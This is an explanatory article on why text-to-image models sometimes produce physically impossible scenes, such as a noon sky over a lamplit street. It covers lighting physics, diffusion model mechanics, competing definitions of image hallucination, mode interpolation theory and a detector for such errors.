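# Physically impossible scenes in AI-generated images: mixed day and night lighting and related hallucinations

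## How image generators work, and what makes a lit scene impossible

A text-to-image model is a computer program that makes a picture from a written description. Many of these pictures pass for photographs, and some show scenes that could not exist. For example, a picture of a city street at midday might show a bright blue sky with sunlit clouds in the upper half, while the lower half is dark except for yellow pools of light on the pavement from street lamps and windows. Each half would look ordinary on its own, but no camera could record the two together on a real street, because a sky that bright would light the pavement too.

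A mixed day and night scene is a single image whose parts show lighting from times of day that cannot coincide. Researchers often class the effect as a hallucination when nobody asked for it, though they define that word in several competing ways.

### Daylight and lamplight

Outdoors by day, nearly all the light comes from the sun. Part of it arrives directly, and part arrives after the air has scattered it, which is why the sky is bright at all. Farid (2022), in *Lighting (In)consistency of Paint by Text*, gives a simple equation for how a matt surface looks under these conditions:

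$$I_k = L \cdot N_k + A$$

$I_k$ is the brightness at pixel $k$, $L$ is an arrow pointing toward the sun, $N_k$ is the direction the surface faces at that pixel, and $A$ is the ambient light, which outdoors comes mostly from the sky. $L$ and $A$ have no subscript $k$ because they are the same at every pixel. The sun is so far away that its direction is the same for everything in view, so two white walls that face the same way in full sun must be equally bright. Pavement in a building's shadow gets no direct sunlight but is still lit by the sky. In the impossible street, the pavement is lit by neither, even though the sky overhead is bright.

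Daylight is far brighter than street lighting. Illuminance, the amount of light falling on a surface, is measured in lux. In *How Dark Does It Get During a Total Solar Eclipse?*, the astronomy writer Rick Fienberg gives a figure of about 100,000 lux for noon on a sunny day, which he confirmed with a professional light meter. Performance in Lighting's *EN 13201-2:2015*, a manufacturer's copy of the European road-lighting standard, lists classes from 7.5 to 50 lux for junctions and slow roads, including one at 10 lux. Noon sunlight is about 10,000 times as bright as that, a difference of about 13.3 stops in photography, where each stop doubles the light.

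The lamp's light also adds to the daylight. Sunlit pavement under a lamp receives 100,010 lux, and the pavement a few metres away receives 100,000. That difference of one part in ten thousand is far too small to see as a pool of light. No camera setting can make the pool visible, because a longer exposure brightens everything in the frame by the same factor. The lamp itself can still be visibly on at noon without breaking any law of optics.

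How firmly this rules out lamplight by day depends on the lamp and, even more, on the shade. *Light pollution and habitat fragmentation in the grey mouse lemur*, an ecological experiment, based its brightest setting on 77 sodium street lamps in one city, which averaged 51.5 lux. That figure reduces the gap to full sun to about 11 stops. *Improving filter recommendations*, a field test of light-sensitive spectacles, recorded a median of 370 lux in shade and a minimum of 103. A bright lamp could show in shade that deep, such as under an arcade, but it could not be the only light in an open street. Exposure tables for photographers imply an even smaller gap of seven or eight stops between a sunlit scene and a street at night, presumably because a night street includes bright signs and windows as well as dim pavement.

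Shadows and colour also help show whether a scene's lighting is possible. In sunlight, every shadow on level ground points away from the sun, and its length depends on the sun's height. Lamps stand close to what they light, so shadows point outward in different directions around each post. *Colour vision in nocturnal insects* (Warrant and Somanathan, 2022) explains that air scatters short wavelengths most, which makes the daytime sky bluer than the sun. Sunlight turns orange near sunset. Once the sun is a few degrees below the horizon, the remaining light takes a long path through the ozone layer, which absorbs the longer wavelengths, and the landscape turns intensely blue. Sodium lamps give a much redder light, though cities are now replacing them with white LEDs.

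*Variation of outdoor illumination as a function of solar elevation* (Spitschan, Aguirre and colleagues, 2016) measured the light coming down from the sky in Philadelphia and in a dark rural park. The two places had nearly the same spectrum by day and in early twilight, but the spectra diverged later. In the city, artificial light dominated once the sun was about 8 degrees below the horizon, while at noon it had no comparable effect.

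### Real scenes that look mixed

Lamplight stands out when daylight has fallen to roughly the lamp's level. The table compares several outdoor conditions with a lamp that provides 10 lux.

| Condition | Approximate lux | Stops above or below the lamp | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunny noon | 100,000 | 13.3 above | Fienberg |
| Noon, with the moon covering 99% of the sun | 1,000 | 6.6 above | Fienberg |
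| Shade by day (median) | 370 | 5.2 above | *Improving filter recommendations* |
| Total eclipse | 5 | 1 below | Fienberg |
| Moonlight | 0.2 | 5.6 below | Spitschan and colleagues |
| Starlight | 0.001 | 13.3 below | Spitschan and colleagues |

Twilight is the most common way to get a glowing sky and glowing lamps into one real photograph. *Mesopic Illumination in Natural Environments* tracked summer sunsets at three places in Buenos Aires and found that the dim period, which begins when the light drops below 40 lux, lasted about 25 to 30 minutes. Street lamps can provide 40 lux, so early in this period a lamp and the sky contribute similar amounts of light to the pavement. A photograph taken then shows a deep blue sky and no sun shadows on the ground, unlike the impossible street, which has a noon sky.

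A long exposure under the moon can be more deceptive, because moonlight is reflected sunlight with only a slightly altered colour, and a camera that gathers enough of it records something very like day. Warrant and Somanathan reproduce a photograph that Joseph Shaw took in Yellowstone National Park three hours after sunset, with a nearly full moon rising and the shutter open for 148 seconds. The landscape looks as it would in daytime, except for the stars. A street lamp in such a scene would stand out, because at 10 lux it delivers fifty times as much light as the moon and would probably overexpose the ground beneath it to white.

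During a total solar eclipse, lamps can come on in the middle of the day. WTOP's *Huge crowds await a total solar eclipse in North America* (2024) describes the street lights of Rushville, Indiana, coming on as darkness fell. But an eclipse leaves very little time for lit lamps and daylight to appear together. Fienberg notes that with 99% of the sun covered, the scene is still as bright as an overcast day. The light then falls to about 5 lux in barely a minute, and by that point the bright noon sky has changed to something like twilight, with sunset colours all round the horizon.

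Composite photographs need not show a single moment. Fienberg made one of the 2017 eclipse. A single exposure of a thirtieth of a second showed the sun's inner corona against a black sky, while a blend of 18 frames, some as long as 1.6 seconds, came closer to the sky he had seen. A photographer can use the same technique to join a noon sky to a midnight street, making an impossible scene from two records of real light. Mixed lighting alone therefore cannot prove that a model made a picture.

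### How a diffusion model makes a picture

Many image generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step until an image remains. Aithal, Maini and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation*, set out the standard procedure. Training starts with real pictures, to which the program adds noise:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\varepsilon$$

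Here $x_0$ is the original picture as a list of pixel values, and $\varepsilon$ is a list of random numbers of the same length. The number $\bar\alpha_t$ shrinks from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the step $t$ increases, so $x_t$ is almost pure picture at the start and almost pure noise at the end. Aithal and colleagues used 1,000 steps in their experiments. A neural network receives the noisy picture and the step number and estimates the noise. Training adjusts the network over many pictures and noise levels to reduce the error in that estimate.

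An estimate of the noise is also an estimate of which way to go. The score function is the direction in which a noisy image should change to become more probable, or in mathematical terms the gradient of the logarithm of its probability. It follows directly from the network's estimate $\varepsilon_\theta$:

$$s_\theta(x_t,t) = -\frac{\varepsilon_\theta(x_t,t)}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}$$

The minus sign is the important part. Noise has pushed the picture away from anything plausible, and the score points back.

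To generate a picture, the program starts with pure noise, with no original image beneath it. The network estimates the noise, the program removes a little of it, and the process repeats on what is left. Some versions also add a small amount of fresh noise at each step. At first only faint blotches of light and dark are visible. Over the following steps these become a sky, buildings and a street.

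*An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (Kamb and Ganguli, 2025) compares the process to a guessing game. A network that had learned a perfect score from a finite set of training pictures would weight each picture by how likely it was to be the origin of the noisy image, then move the image toward the weighted average. As the image got closer to one training picture, that picture's weight would grow until the network reproduced it exactly. Such a network could only make copies, so anything new in a generated image, whether a believable street nobody has photographed or a noon sky over a midnight pavement, comes from the network's failure to learn the perfect score.

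The kind of failure depends partly on how the network passes information around the image. A convolutional layer applies the same small filter at every position, so each output depends only on nearby pixels. Stacking layers widens this neighbourhood, but not necessarily to the whole frame. Kamb and Ganguli point out that two pixels whose neighbourhoods don't overlap are generated independently at any given step, though they can still influence each other indirectly over several steps. Attention layers connect distant pixels more directly, because they compare every position with every other and let each use information from all of them. In Kamb and Ganguli's comparisons, attention seemed to produce coherent objects where there would otherwise have been a patchwork of local pieces. In the street scene, attention lets the pavement's brightness depend on the sky's, but whether it does so correctly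 depends on training.

Most large systems run the diffusion process on a compressed version of the image, called the latent, and a separate network then turns the result into pixels. This saves a great deal of computing but discards some information. *Can Diffusion Models Learn Hidden Inter-Feature Rules Behind Images?* (Han, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses a model that works directly on pixels for its experiments, partly to avoid that loss.

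The written prompt enters through a text encoder, a network that turns words into lists of numbers. The image network usually takes these in through cross-attention, in which each position in the image draws on the words most relevant to it. Many systems then strengthen the effect with a technique known as classifier-free guidance. The network estimates the noise twice, once with the prompt $c$ and once without it, and the program exaggerates the difference:

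$$\hat\varepsilon = \varepsilon_\theta(x_t) + w\,[\varepsilon_\theta(x_t,c) - \varepsilon_\theta(x_t)]$$

A guidance weight $w$ above 1 pushes the picture harder toward the prompt, but the formula has no term for light. If a prompt mentions both a noon sky and glowing street lamps, cross-attention could plausibly steer the top of the picture toward the sky phrase and the bottom toward the lamp phrase, and guidance would then reinforce both.

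### Generators that predict image tokens

Other systems generate images much as language models write text. One network divides an image into small pieces and replaces each with a token, a code from a fixed list. A second network, trained on sequences of these tokens, predicts them one at a time from the prompt and the tokens already generated. A decoder then converts the finished sequence into pixels. Google's Parti, from 2022, is an early example of this autoregressive design. Some systems combine it with a diffusion stage that produces the final image.

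A diffusion model revises the whole image at every step, so the sky and the street take shape together. A basic autoregressive model instead fixes each token before it predicts the next. If it works from top to bottom, the sky is complete before it reaches the street. The model can use attention to match the street's lighting to the sky, but the prompt or an unlucky choice among probable tokens can still result in a dark street under a daytime sky.

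### Pictures without a scene

Neither method needs an explicit three-dimensional scene. In traditional computer graphics, an artist places objects, a camera and a sun in a virtual space, and the software calculates where the light goes. If the artist moves the sun, the sky, walls and shadows all change with it. To get a noon sky over a lamplit street, the artist would have to deliberately light the two halves separately. A text-to-image model isn't given a sun. It produces pixel values that are probable given its training pictures and the prompt, so its lighting is consistent only to the extent that the network has learned the regularities that real light leaves in photographs. The design doesn't determine how much of this the network learns, and it may well form some internal stand-in for a light source even though nobody built one in.

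The same freedom permits other impossible scenes. *Perspective (In)consistency of Paint by Text* (Farid, 2022) describes the geometry that real photographs obey and reports violations of it in pictures from DALL·E 2, a generator OpenAI released that year.

- **Conflicting shadows:** lines drawn through points on a shadow and the matching points on the object should all meet at the position of the light in the picture plane, so lines from several objects that miss each other cannot belong to one sun.
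- **Wrong mirror images:** lines that join points on an object to their reflections in a flat mirror should likewise meet at a single point, and some generated reflections fail more plainly by having no sensible connection to the object at all.
- **Parallel lines that do not converge:** a camera shrinks things in proportion to their distance, so the edges of a kitchen counter and the rows of floor tiles running alongside it should head for the same vanishing point.

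## Error or invention: definitions of hallucination in images

People sometimes ask for pictures that break the laws of light, so we cannot tell from physics alone whether a model has made a mistake. Researchers who call such pictures hallucinations use at least three definitions of the word. Under all three, a hallucination is something that a model supplies without justification, but the definitions differ on whether that justification should come from real images, the facts of the world, or the prompt.

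### Improbable, false or unrequested

Aithal and colleagues define hallucination by probability. Let $q(x)$ be the probability (strictly, the probability density) of a picture $x$ among real data. The hallucinations are then the set

$$H_\varepsilon(q) = \{x : q(x) < \varepsilon\}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is zero or too small to matter in practice. All other pictures belong to the support, the set of images that the real data distribution can produce. A picture can be new without being a hallucination. An ordinary street that nobody has ever photographed still lies within the support.

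This definition is easy to apply when researchers make the training data themselves. Aithal and colleagues trained a model on small black-and-white images with three columns, where a triangle could appear only on the left, a square only in the middle and a pentagon only on the right. A small fraction of the images the model generated contained the same shape twice, which the program that made the training data could not have produced. The model took no prompt, and the definition does not require one.

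For photographs, nobody can write down $q$, and whether an image counts as a hallucination depends on which real data $q$ describes. If $q$ covers only single-exposure photographs, a noon sky over a lamplit pavement has a probability of zero or very close to it. If $q$ covers everything on the web, it includes composites and reproductions of surrealist paintings, so the scene may well lie inside the support. Too high a threshold would also classify rare but real sights as hallucinations, such as street lamps glowing at midday during an eclipse.

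Lim and Shim (2024), in *Addressing Image Hallucination in Text-to-Image Generation through Factual Image Retrieval*, compare pictures with the world instead. In their usage, an image hallucination is a picture that fails to reflect the facts and common sense that the prompt conveys. They adapt three categories from a survey of errors in language models:

- **Factual inconsistency caused by co-occurrence bias** comes from lopsided training data. Given the prompt "The Statue of Liberty in 1890", OpenAI's DALL·E 3 drew the statue in its familiar blue-green, although its copper was still brown at that date.
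- **Outdated knowledge** covers failures to keep track of time. A request for the chancellor of Germany in 2015 did not produce Angela Merkel.
- **Factual fabrication** covers scenes that are unlikely or impossible in reality. Lim and Shim's example is heavy snow around the Golden Gate Bridge in winter, in a city where snow hardly ever falls.

A mixed day and night scene fits best under fabrication, though that label does not explain why the model drew it. The categories overlap because fabrication describes a result, while the other two describe causes. For example, the snow at the Golden Gate could easily come from the frequent pairing of winter with snow in training pictures, which would make it a case of co-occurrence bias as well as fabrication.

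A follow-up, *Evaluating Image Hallucination in Text-to-Image Generation with Question-Answering* (Lim, Choi and Shim, 2024), narrows the idea to checkable facts. The researchers took 200 prompts from science and history textbooks and wrote five multiple-choice questions about each. Some answers depend on facts that the prompt leaves out, such as the number of hydrogen atoms in a picture of a water molecule. A vision-language model, which takes in both images and text, answered the questions from the generated pictures. It was right about two-thirds of the time with DALL·E 3's pictures, compared with 86 to 87% of the time with genuine images. The scores for generated images probably understate ordinary performance, because the researchers picked the image with the plainest mistake for each prompt and image generator. They are also of little use for studying mixed lighting, because the questions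 cover categories such as colour, number and shape but not light.

Kasaei and Rohban (2025), in *Hallucination as an Upper Bound*, a short position paper, judge a picture by its prompt. They separate hallucination from prompt mismatch, which is a failure to draw something the user asked for. Most evaluations look for what is missing, and Kasaei and Rohban want researchers to look at what the model has added as well. Suppose a prompt names a set of objects $O$, and the picture also contains a non-empty set $O'$ with

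$$O' \cap O = \varnothing$$

Everything in $O'$ is then an object hallucination, such as oranges in "a bowl of apples" or pedestrians in "a street with cars". An attribute hallucination is a property the prompt doesn't imply, as when "a doctor" is consistently shown as a man in a white coat. A relation hallucination is a connection the prompt doesn't request, as when images for "a man and a dog" always show the man holding a leash. These additions can be plausible, and Kasaei and Rohban say the relations "are not errors per se".

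Taken literally, the rule for attributes would count every picture as containing a hallucination, because even a photograph of a street has to show some kind of weather and light, whether or not the prompt mentions them. Kasaei and Rohban also describe hallucinations as driven by bias, and many of their examples concern what a model does "always" or "consistently". That suggests a more workable reading, in which the evidence is a pattern across many pictures, such as a hundred male doctors in a row, rather than a single picture of one. Mixed lighting fits this reading less well, because it is an occasional accident rather than a learned default.

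### One street, four cases

Variations of the same street scene count as hallucinations under some definitions but not others. In the table below, the prompt is "a city street" unless the user wanted the mixed day and night scene. The real data are single-exposure photographs, and Kasaei and Rohban's rules apply as written.

| Picture | Aithal and colleagues | Lim and Shim | Kasaei and Rohban | Prompt mismatch? |
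|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed day and night street that nobody requested | Hallucination | Hallucination (fabrication) | Hallucination (attribute) | No |
| Mixed day and night street that the user requested | Hallucination | Not a hallucination | Not a hallucination | No |
| Ordinary dusk, after a request for the mixed street | Not a hallucination | Not a hallucination | Not a hallucination | Yes |
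| Ordinary street with an unrequested pedestrian | Not a hallucination | Not a hallucination | Hallucination (object) | No |

Only the unrequested scene that mixes day and night is a hallucination under all three definitions. It qualifies under one because it is improbable among real photographs, under another because it conflicts with how light behaves, and under the third because it includes lighting that wasn't in the prompt.

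A scene that mixes day and night at the user's request is the hardest case to classify. It is a hallucination under Aithal and colleagues' formula, even though it is exactly what the user asked for. It could also be one under Lim and Shim's original wording, since fabrication covers impossible scenes. The table follows the later paper, in which Lim and colleagues use the term only when the prompt is factually accurate and exclude pictures that people have deliberately made strange.

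None of the three definitions would count the dusk picture as a hallucination, so a researcher who counted only hallucinations would record a success even though the picture would disappoint the user. One passage of Lim and Shim's paper includes mismatches with the prompt under image hallucination, while another excludes simple mismatches.

### Impossible scenes made on purpose

The Belgian surrealist René Magritte painted a night street under a daytime sky in *The Empire of Light*, a series of 27 paintings, 17 in oil and 10 in gouache, that he made between the 1940s and the 1960s. The Peggy Guggenheim Collection in Venice owns a version from 1953–54 and notes that the combination of day and night is the painting's only fantastic element.

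The lighting is as impossible as in any accidental mixed scene, but Magritte left a record that he intended it. In a commentary for a 1956 television programme, which Christie's mentions in its description of another version, he explained that he had thought of a night landscape with a daytime sky and painted it. Two years later he tried the reverse, a sunlit landscape under stars and a crescent moon, but in a letter he called it a total failure.

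Researchers also commission impossible scenes, mainly to test models that interpret images. *Breaking Common Sense* (Bitton-Guetta, Bitton and colleagues, 2023) presents WHOOPS!, a dataset of 500 deliberately odd pictures. Thirty designers made them with image generators such as Midjourney. They started with two things that belong together, such as Albert Einstein and a notebook, and replaced one with something that doesn't fit, such as a smartphone.

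A usable picture took about 25 rounds. The designers had to make the planned oddity clear and remove any others that might distract from it, and they checked the result with three independent people. The same generators therefore produced both the inventions in the finished pictures and, presumably, hallucinations in many of the discarded drafts.

Bitton-Guetta and colleagues acknowledge that weirdness is subjective and varies between cultures. They tested this with 100 odd pictures and their ordinary counterparts. The majority vote of three annotators was right for 92% of the pictures, but all three agreed on only 70%. An odd picture also doesn't have to be impossible. Lim and colleagues point to a WHOOPS! prompt about a little girl in front of a blackboard covered in formulas, a scene that could easily appear in a real photograph.

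In *DiffuSyn Bench*, Zhou and Hong (2024) automatically planted errors in generated images. One copy of the language model GPT-4 wrote a scene, another invented an error, and a third combined them into a prompt for DALL·E 3. The final set has 287 pictures with biological errors, 289 that mix historical eras and 272 with logical inconsistencies.

DALL·E 3 often failed to draw the planned error. Zhou and Hong give the example of a prompt in which a tree's shadow faces the sun. They added a language model to screen out prompts that were unlikely to work. Under the full procedure, 5.8% of the pictures failed, compared with 28.1% when a single copy of GPT-4 wrote the prompts. Farid had found inconsistent shadows in pictures from the earlier DALL·E 2, although nobody had asked for errors. An image generator can evidently make mistakes with shadows but still be unable to produce a particular mistake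 on request.

Zhou and Hong also compared planted errors with accidental ones, which they picked from a public collection of generated images and described by hand. All four vision-language models they tested scored lower on the accidental errors. They attribute this to the accidental ones being smaller and less obvious. A model's score on planted errors may therefore overstate how well it would catch accidental ones, though a mixed day and night scene is an unusually large error because it can fill the whole frame.

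### Requests that models fail to draw

A user who asks for an impossible scene may get an ordinary one. In *Image Generation from Contextually Contradictory Prompts*, a paper from the 2026 CVPR conference on computer vision, Huberman, Patashnik and colleagues trace many such failures to associations that the model learned in training. They say that concept A contextually contradicts concept B if the model associates A with a third concept, C, that conflicts with B. For example, given the prompt "A butterfly is in a bee's hive", their test model tends to generate a butterfly on a flower. A butterfly can be in a hive, but the model has learned to put butterflies on flowers. By contrast, a girl who smiles and frowns at the same time would be a direct contradiction.

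Huberman and colleagues looked at attention maps, which show the parts of a picture that each word of the prompt influences. In a picture of a howling wolf, "howling" influenced the moon as well as the wolf's mouth. For "a woman writing with a dart", "writing" and "dart" both influenced the area around her hand, but "writing" had the stronger effect, and the model drew a pen.

The order in which a diffusion model builds a picture makes this worse. The broad layout forms in the early steps, and later steps can add detail but can't easily undo it. With the prompt "a howling wolf and a flying bat at midday", a night sky and a moon appeared early and stayed.

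The impossible street poses a similar problem. Most photographs of glowing street lamps are taken at night, and night conflicts with a noon sky. A model could resolve the conflict in its first few steps by producing a dusk scene, where a blue sky and lit lamps can occur together. This is an inference from the wolf example, because none of the prompts in the paper's two new test sets describes a noon sky over a lamplit street.

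The proposed remedy, stage-aware prompting, changes the prompt while the picture is forming. A language model looks for the conflict and writes a sequence of up to three prompts, ending with the user's own. For the wolf and the bat, the image model starts with a dog and a bird at midday, which are not associated with night. By the time the prompt switches to a wolf and a bat, the daytime layout is in place. Each stand-in has to roughly match the shape and behaviour of the animal it replaces. When Huberman and colleagues used a rat instead of a bird, nothing in the early layout was flying, and the final picture showed a sitting wolf with bat wings.

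They tried the method on two image models, FLUX.1 [dev] and Stable Diffusion 3.0, without retraining either. The test prompts included Whoops-Hard, a set of 100 difficult prompts from WHOOPS!, and ContraBench, a new set of 40 contradictory prompts. OpenAI's GPT-4o graded how well each picture matched its prompt, from 20 to 100.

| Image model | WHOOPS! | Whoops-Hard | ContraBench |
|---|---|---|---|
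| FLUX | 78.85 | 44.3 | 57.16 |
| FLUX with stage-aware prompting | 85.10 | 62.13 | 66.16 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.0 | 82.63 | 55.73 | 57.5 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.0 with stage-aware prompting | 85.87 | 64.40 | 65.33 |

The gain is largest where FLUX did worst, but the best average on Whoops-Hard is still only slightly above 60, a score that means the main subjects are present but important attributes or actions are missing or wrong. GPT-4o both wrote the stand-in prompts and graded the results, which could have favoured the method. A study with human judges reduces this concern. In 1,464 comparisons, 61 people preferred the new method's match to the prompt 70 to 81% of the time, depending on the rival method.

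The preprint *Image Generation from Contextually Contradictory Prompts* (2025) lists all the prompts in Whoops-Hard. Several concern the sky: stars beside a bright afternoon sun, a rainbow in a stormy night sky, and lightning striking a shack on a sunny day. The published scores are averages over the whole set, so they do not show whether impossible skies are harder to generate than other contradictions, such as a blue Shrek.

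The preprint also attributes 63.3% of the remaining failures to the language model choosing an unsuitable stand-in, and another 33.3% to limits of the image model. Huberman and colleagues show one failure involving light, where the prompt asked for a cat's shadow facing the wrong way. They explain that a method that works only through text can't fix an image model's trouble with precise orientation.

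Sometimes the model draws the requested scene in a different style. According to the preprint, FLUX often turned unrealistic requests into cartoons, even when the prompt specified a realistic photograph. A user who wanted a photograph of Magritte's street might therefore get an illustration with the sky and street lit as requested.

### Where intent stops helping

Magritte painted a night street under a daytime sky on purpose, but a model can produce an identical picture by accident. An ordinary dusk can also be an error if the user asked for an impossible mix of day and night. Whether an image is an error therefore depends on what the user intended, and researchers usually have only a short prompt as evidence of that.

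Hutchinson, Baldridge and Prabhakaran (2022), in *Underspecification in Scene Description-to-Depiction Tasks*, point out that any description of reasonable length leaves out most of what a picture has to show, such as the position of the light source and whether there should be shadows. Writers omit these details because they expect readers to assume the usual. They rarely mention, for example, that the people in a scene are wearing clothes.

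Someone who types "a city street" would probably accept a scene set at noon, dusk or midnight, but might not accept one that combines noon and midnight. Calling the mixed scene an error therefore assumes that the user expected light to behave normally, which we can't confirm from the prompt alone.

Hutchinson and colleagues describe two ways for a system to handle missing details. It can make the picture as vague as the text, for instance by blurring the background or drawing stick figures, or it can produce several pictures that cover the likely meanings. The lighting in a photograph can't be vague, so the sensible response to "a city street" would be a set with one picture at noon, another at dusk and another at night, whereas a mixed scene combines two of these times in one frame.

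Whether an impossible scene counts as an error can also depend on style. Hutchinson and colleagues allow for scenes from imagined worlds as well as the real one, and for pictures in the style of cartoons, woodcuts or paintings. The prompt "A city street in the style of a surrealist painting" arguably permits a mix of day and night without mentioning either. If the prompt names no style, it is unclear whether the laws of optics should apply. A photorealistic image makes viewers expect real light, but the user may not have asked for that style. Hutchinson and colleagues question treating photorealism as the ideal, a habit they trace in one case partly to the use of photographs for training and evaluation.

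A user can also adopt an accidental result on purpose. For example, someone might ask for a city street, get a noon sky over lamplit pavement and decide to use it as an album cover. The prompt did not call for that lighting, but the user chose it deliberately by publishing the picture. Similarly, the WHOOPS! designers revised their prompts over many rounds in response to the generator's output, so some of their intentions may have formed along the way. Someone who later sees such a picture without its prompt can judge whether the lighting is possible, but can't tell whether anyone wanted it.

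### Objections to the word

Some researchers would rather not use the word "hallucination". It means perceiving something that isn't there, and an image generator doesn't perceive anything. The computer scientist Mary Shaw has objected that the word makes software seem human and passes off plain errors as quirks. Usama Fayyad, who directs an AI institute at Northeastern University, says the word is vague. In images, for example, one definition counts a harmless pedestrian as a hallucination, while another excludes an impossible sky if the user wanted it.

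The word "hallucination" can also give a false idea of how the errors arise, because it suggests a fault in a process that normally records what is there. A diffusion model has no scene to record, and it makes believable and impossible streets by the same steps.

In computer vision, the term had an older, more favourable meaning. Around 2000, "face hallucination" meant deliberately adding plausible detail to a blurry picture of a face to make it sharper. Kasaei and Rohban's definition is closer to that sense than the others because it includes plausible additions that may be harmless.

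Critics have suggested replacing "hallucination" with terms such as "confabulation" and "mirage", and Emily Bender and Nanna Inie have proposed "undesirable output". Their phrase avoids comparison with a mind, but whether it applies to an image depends on what someone wants. A noon sky over a lamplit street would be undesirable output for a user who wanted a realistic photograph, but not for one who was happy to keep it.

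## Theory: blending between separate kinds of picture

A diffusion model can generate an impossible picture even if every picture in its training data was possible. Aithal and colleagues trace such errors to mode interpolation. A mode is a cluster of similar, probable images, such as daytime streets, and mode interpolation means generating a sample between two modes, where there are no real data. They first studied it in models that generate single numbers instead of pictures, because they could then calculate exactly what the model should have learned.

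### Numbers that should not occur

Aithal and colleagues drew 50,000 training numbers from three bell curves, or Gaussians, centred on 1, 2 and 3. Each curve had a standard deviation σ of 0.05, so nearly all the numbers fell within 0.15 of a centre. They trained a diffusion model on these numbers and used it to generate 100 million more.

None of the generated numbers should have been near 1.5. That value is 0.5, or ten standard deviations, from the two nearest cluster centres, where a bell curve has dropped to $e^{-50}$ of its peak height, about 2 × 10⁻²². The cut-off for a hallucination was six standard deviations, which a perfect model would exceed only about once in 500 million draws. The trained model still produced some numbers in the gaps, though fewer further from the centres. Chandran, Anumasa and Liu (2025) trained a model on clusters at the same three positions in *Laplacian Score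 Sharpening for Mitigating Hallucination in Diffusion Models*, and 250 of its 100,000 samples fell between the clusters.

The explanation lies in the score function, which gives the direction in which a noisy sample should move. For these three clusters, the true score is

$$s(x) = \frac{m(x) - x}{\sigma^2}$$

where $m(x)$ is an average of the three centres, weighted by how likely each one is to have produced $x$. At 1.49, the cluster at 1 is by far the likeliest origin, so $m$ is about 1.02 and the score is about −189, a hard push to the left. At 1.51 the score is about +189, an equally hard push to the right. The true score therefore reverses completely within a distance of 0.02.

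A neural network has trouble learning such a steep jump. The score it learns passes gradually through zero, so a number near 1.5 gets only a weak push in either direction and may still be there after the last step. This matters mostly at the end of the process, because earlier on, heavy noise blurs the clusters together and the true score also changes gradually. Aithal and colleagues saw the network smooth the jump most clearly in about the last 20 of the 1,000 steps.

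To check this explanation, they ran the same process with the true score in place of the network's estimate, and the in-between numbers disappeared. In *Score-Control for Hallucination Reduction in Diffusion Models*, Bhosale, Devulapally and colleagues (2026) instead made the learned score smoother, either by penalising large weights in the network or by giving it less training data, and more samples fell into the gaps. Together, the two experiments are strong evidence that smoothing causes the errors, at least for numbers on a line.

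Chen (2025), in *On the Interpolation Effect of Score Smoothing in Diffusion Models*, solved an even simpler case exactly. The training set has just two points, −1 and 1. A parameter δ, between 0 and 1, describes how sharp the learned score is when denoising begins, and 1 means no smoothing at all. A sample that starts at $x$ then ends at

$$x_{\text{final}} = \begin{cases} x/(1-\delta) & \text{if } |x| \le 1-\delta \\ \pm 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

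With δ at 0.5, a sample that starts at 0.7 ends on the training point at 1, but one that starts at 0.2 ends at 0.4. Every sample that starts in the middle region ends between the two training points.

Chen calls these in-between results a simple form of creativity rather than errors, because a model that learned the score function perfectly could only copy its training data. Whether an in-between sample is a welcome novelty or a hallucination depends on what the real data contain at that point, and the network has no direct information about that.

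### Grids, shapes and hands

Aithal and colleagues found that three things reduced the number of in-between samples: more training data, more denoising steps and a wider gap between modes. When they moved the cluster at 3 to 4, far fewer samples fell between 2 and 4 than between 1 and 2. Bhosale and colleagues later derived a formula that fits this pattern. If a point lies at distance $\delta_x$ from the nearest dense region of data, the model gives it a probability density of at least

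$$p_\theta(x) \ge C_b \exp\left(-S\delta_x - \tfrac{L}{2}\delta_x^2\right)$$

Here $C_b$ is the lowest density on the edge of the dense region, $S$ is the largest size the score can reach, and $L$ is the fastest rate at which the score can change. A smooth score has a small $L$, which keeps this minimum high. The minimum drops quickly with distance. Because it is only a minimum, a sharper score allows the model to put less probability in the gaps but does not guarantee that it will.

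In two dimensions, Aithal and colleagues trained a model on 100,000 points in 25 clusters arranged in a square grid. The stray samples lay between nearest neighbours, along the rows and columns. They then rotated the grid into a diamond, so that horizontally adjacent clusters were diagonal neighbours in the grid, about 1.4 times as far apart as nearest neighbours. No stray samples appeared on the horizontal lines between these clusters.

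The result of the simple-shapes test, in which a model sometimes drew the same shape twice, is harder to explain by averaging. Averaging a picture with a white square at the top and one with a white square at the bottom gives two grey squares, but the model drew two solid white ones. Aithal and colleagues conclude that the model interpolated in representation space, between the features it computes internally, rather than between pixels.

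The paper's evidence is a map of the activity in the network's most compressed layer. Pictures with a high square formed one region, pictures with a low square another, and pictures with both lay in between. This evidence is only suggestive, because the map was made with t-SNE, which reduces many dimensions to two and can distort distances. The map also doesn't quite match the paper's formal definition, which describes interpolation in input space rather than in the network's internal activity. *When to Lock Attention* (2026), a paper on video generation, restates the definition in terms of representation space.

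Aithal and colleagues also trained a model on 5,000 photographs of hands against a plain white background. It generated some hands with missing fingers and others with six to eight. The training pictures showed the hands clearly, so the common explanation that hands in ordinary photographs are small or partly hidden can't fully account for these errors. Aithal and colleagues compare the extra fingers to the extra squares, but the case for interpolation is weaker here than it was for numbers, because they could not calculate a true score for hands and see whether the errors went away.

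### A detector based on unstable predictions

At every step, the network's noise estimate implies a guess at the finished picture:

$$\hat x_0 = \frac{x_t - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\varepsilon_\theta(x_t,t)}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}$$

For an ordinary sample, this guess settles down. For a sample stranded between modes it keeps shifting, because the score changes steeply there and a small movement can alter the prediction a great deal. Aithal and colleagues therefore measure how much the guess varies over a chosen range of steps, from $T_1$ to $T_2$:

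$$\mathrm{Hal}(x) = \frac{1}{|T_2-T_1|}\sum_{t=T_1}^{T_2}\left(\hat x_0^{(t)} - \overline{\hat x_0}\right)^2$$

The bar marks the average guess over the same range. A program can then discard any sample whose score is above a threshold. On synthetic data, Aithal and colleagues report that this removed over 95% of hallucinations and kept 96% of valid samples. The detector did less well on hands.

| Data | Hallucinations removed | Valid samples kept |
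|---|---|---|
| Three clusters of numbers | 95% | 98% |
| Grid of 25 clusters | 96% | 95% |
| Simple shapes | 95% | 95% |
| Hands | 80% | 81% |

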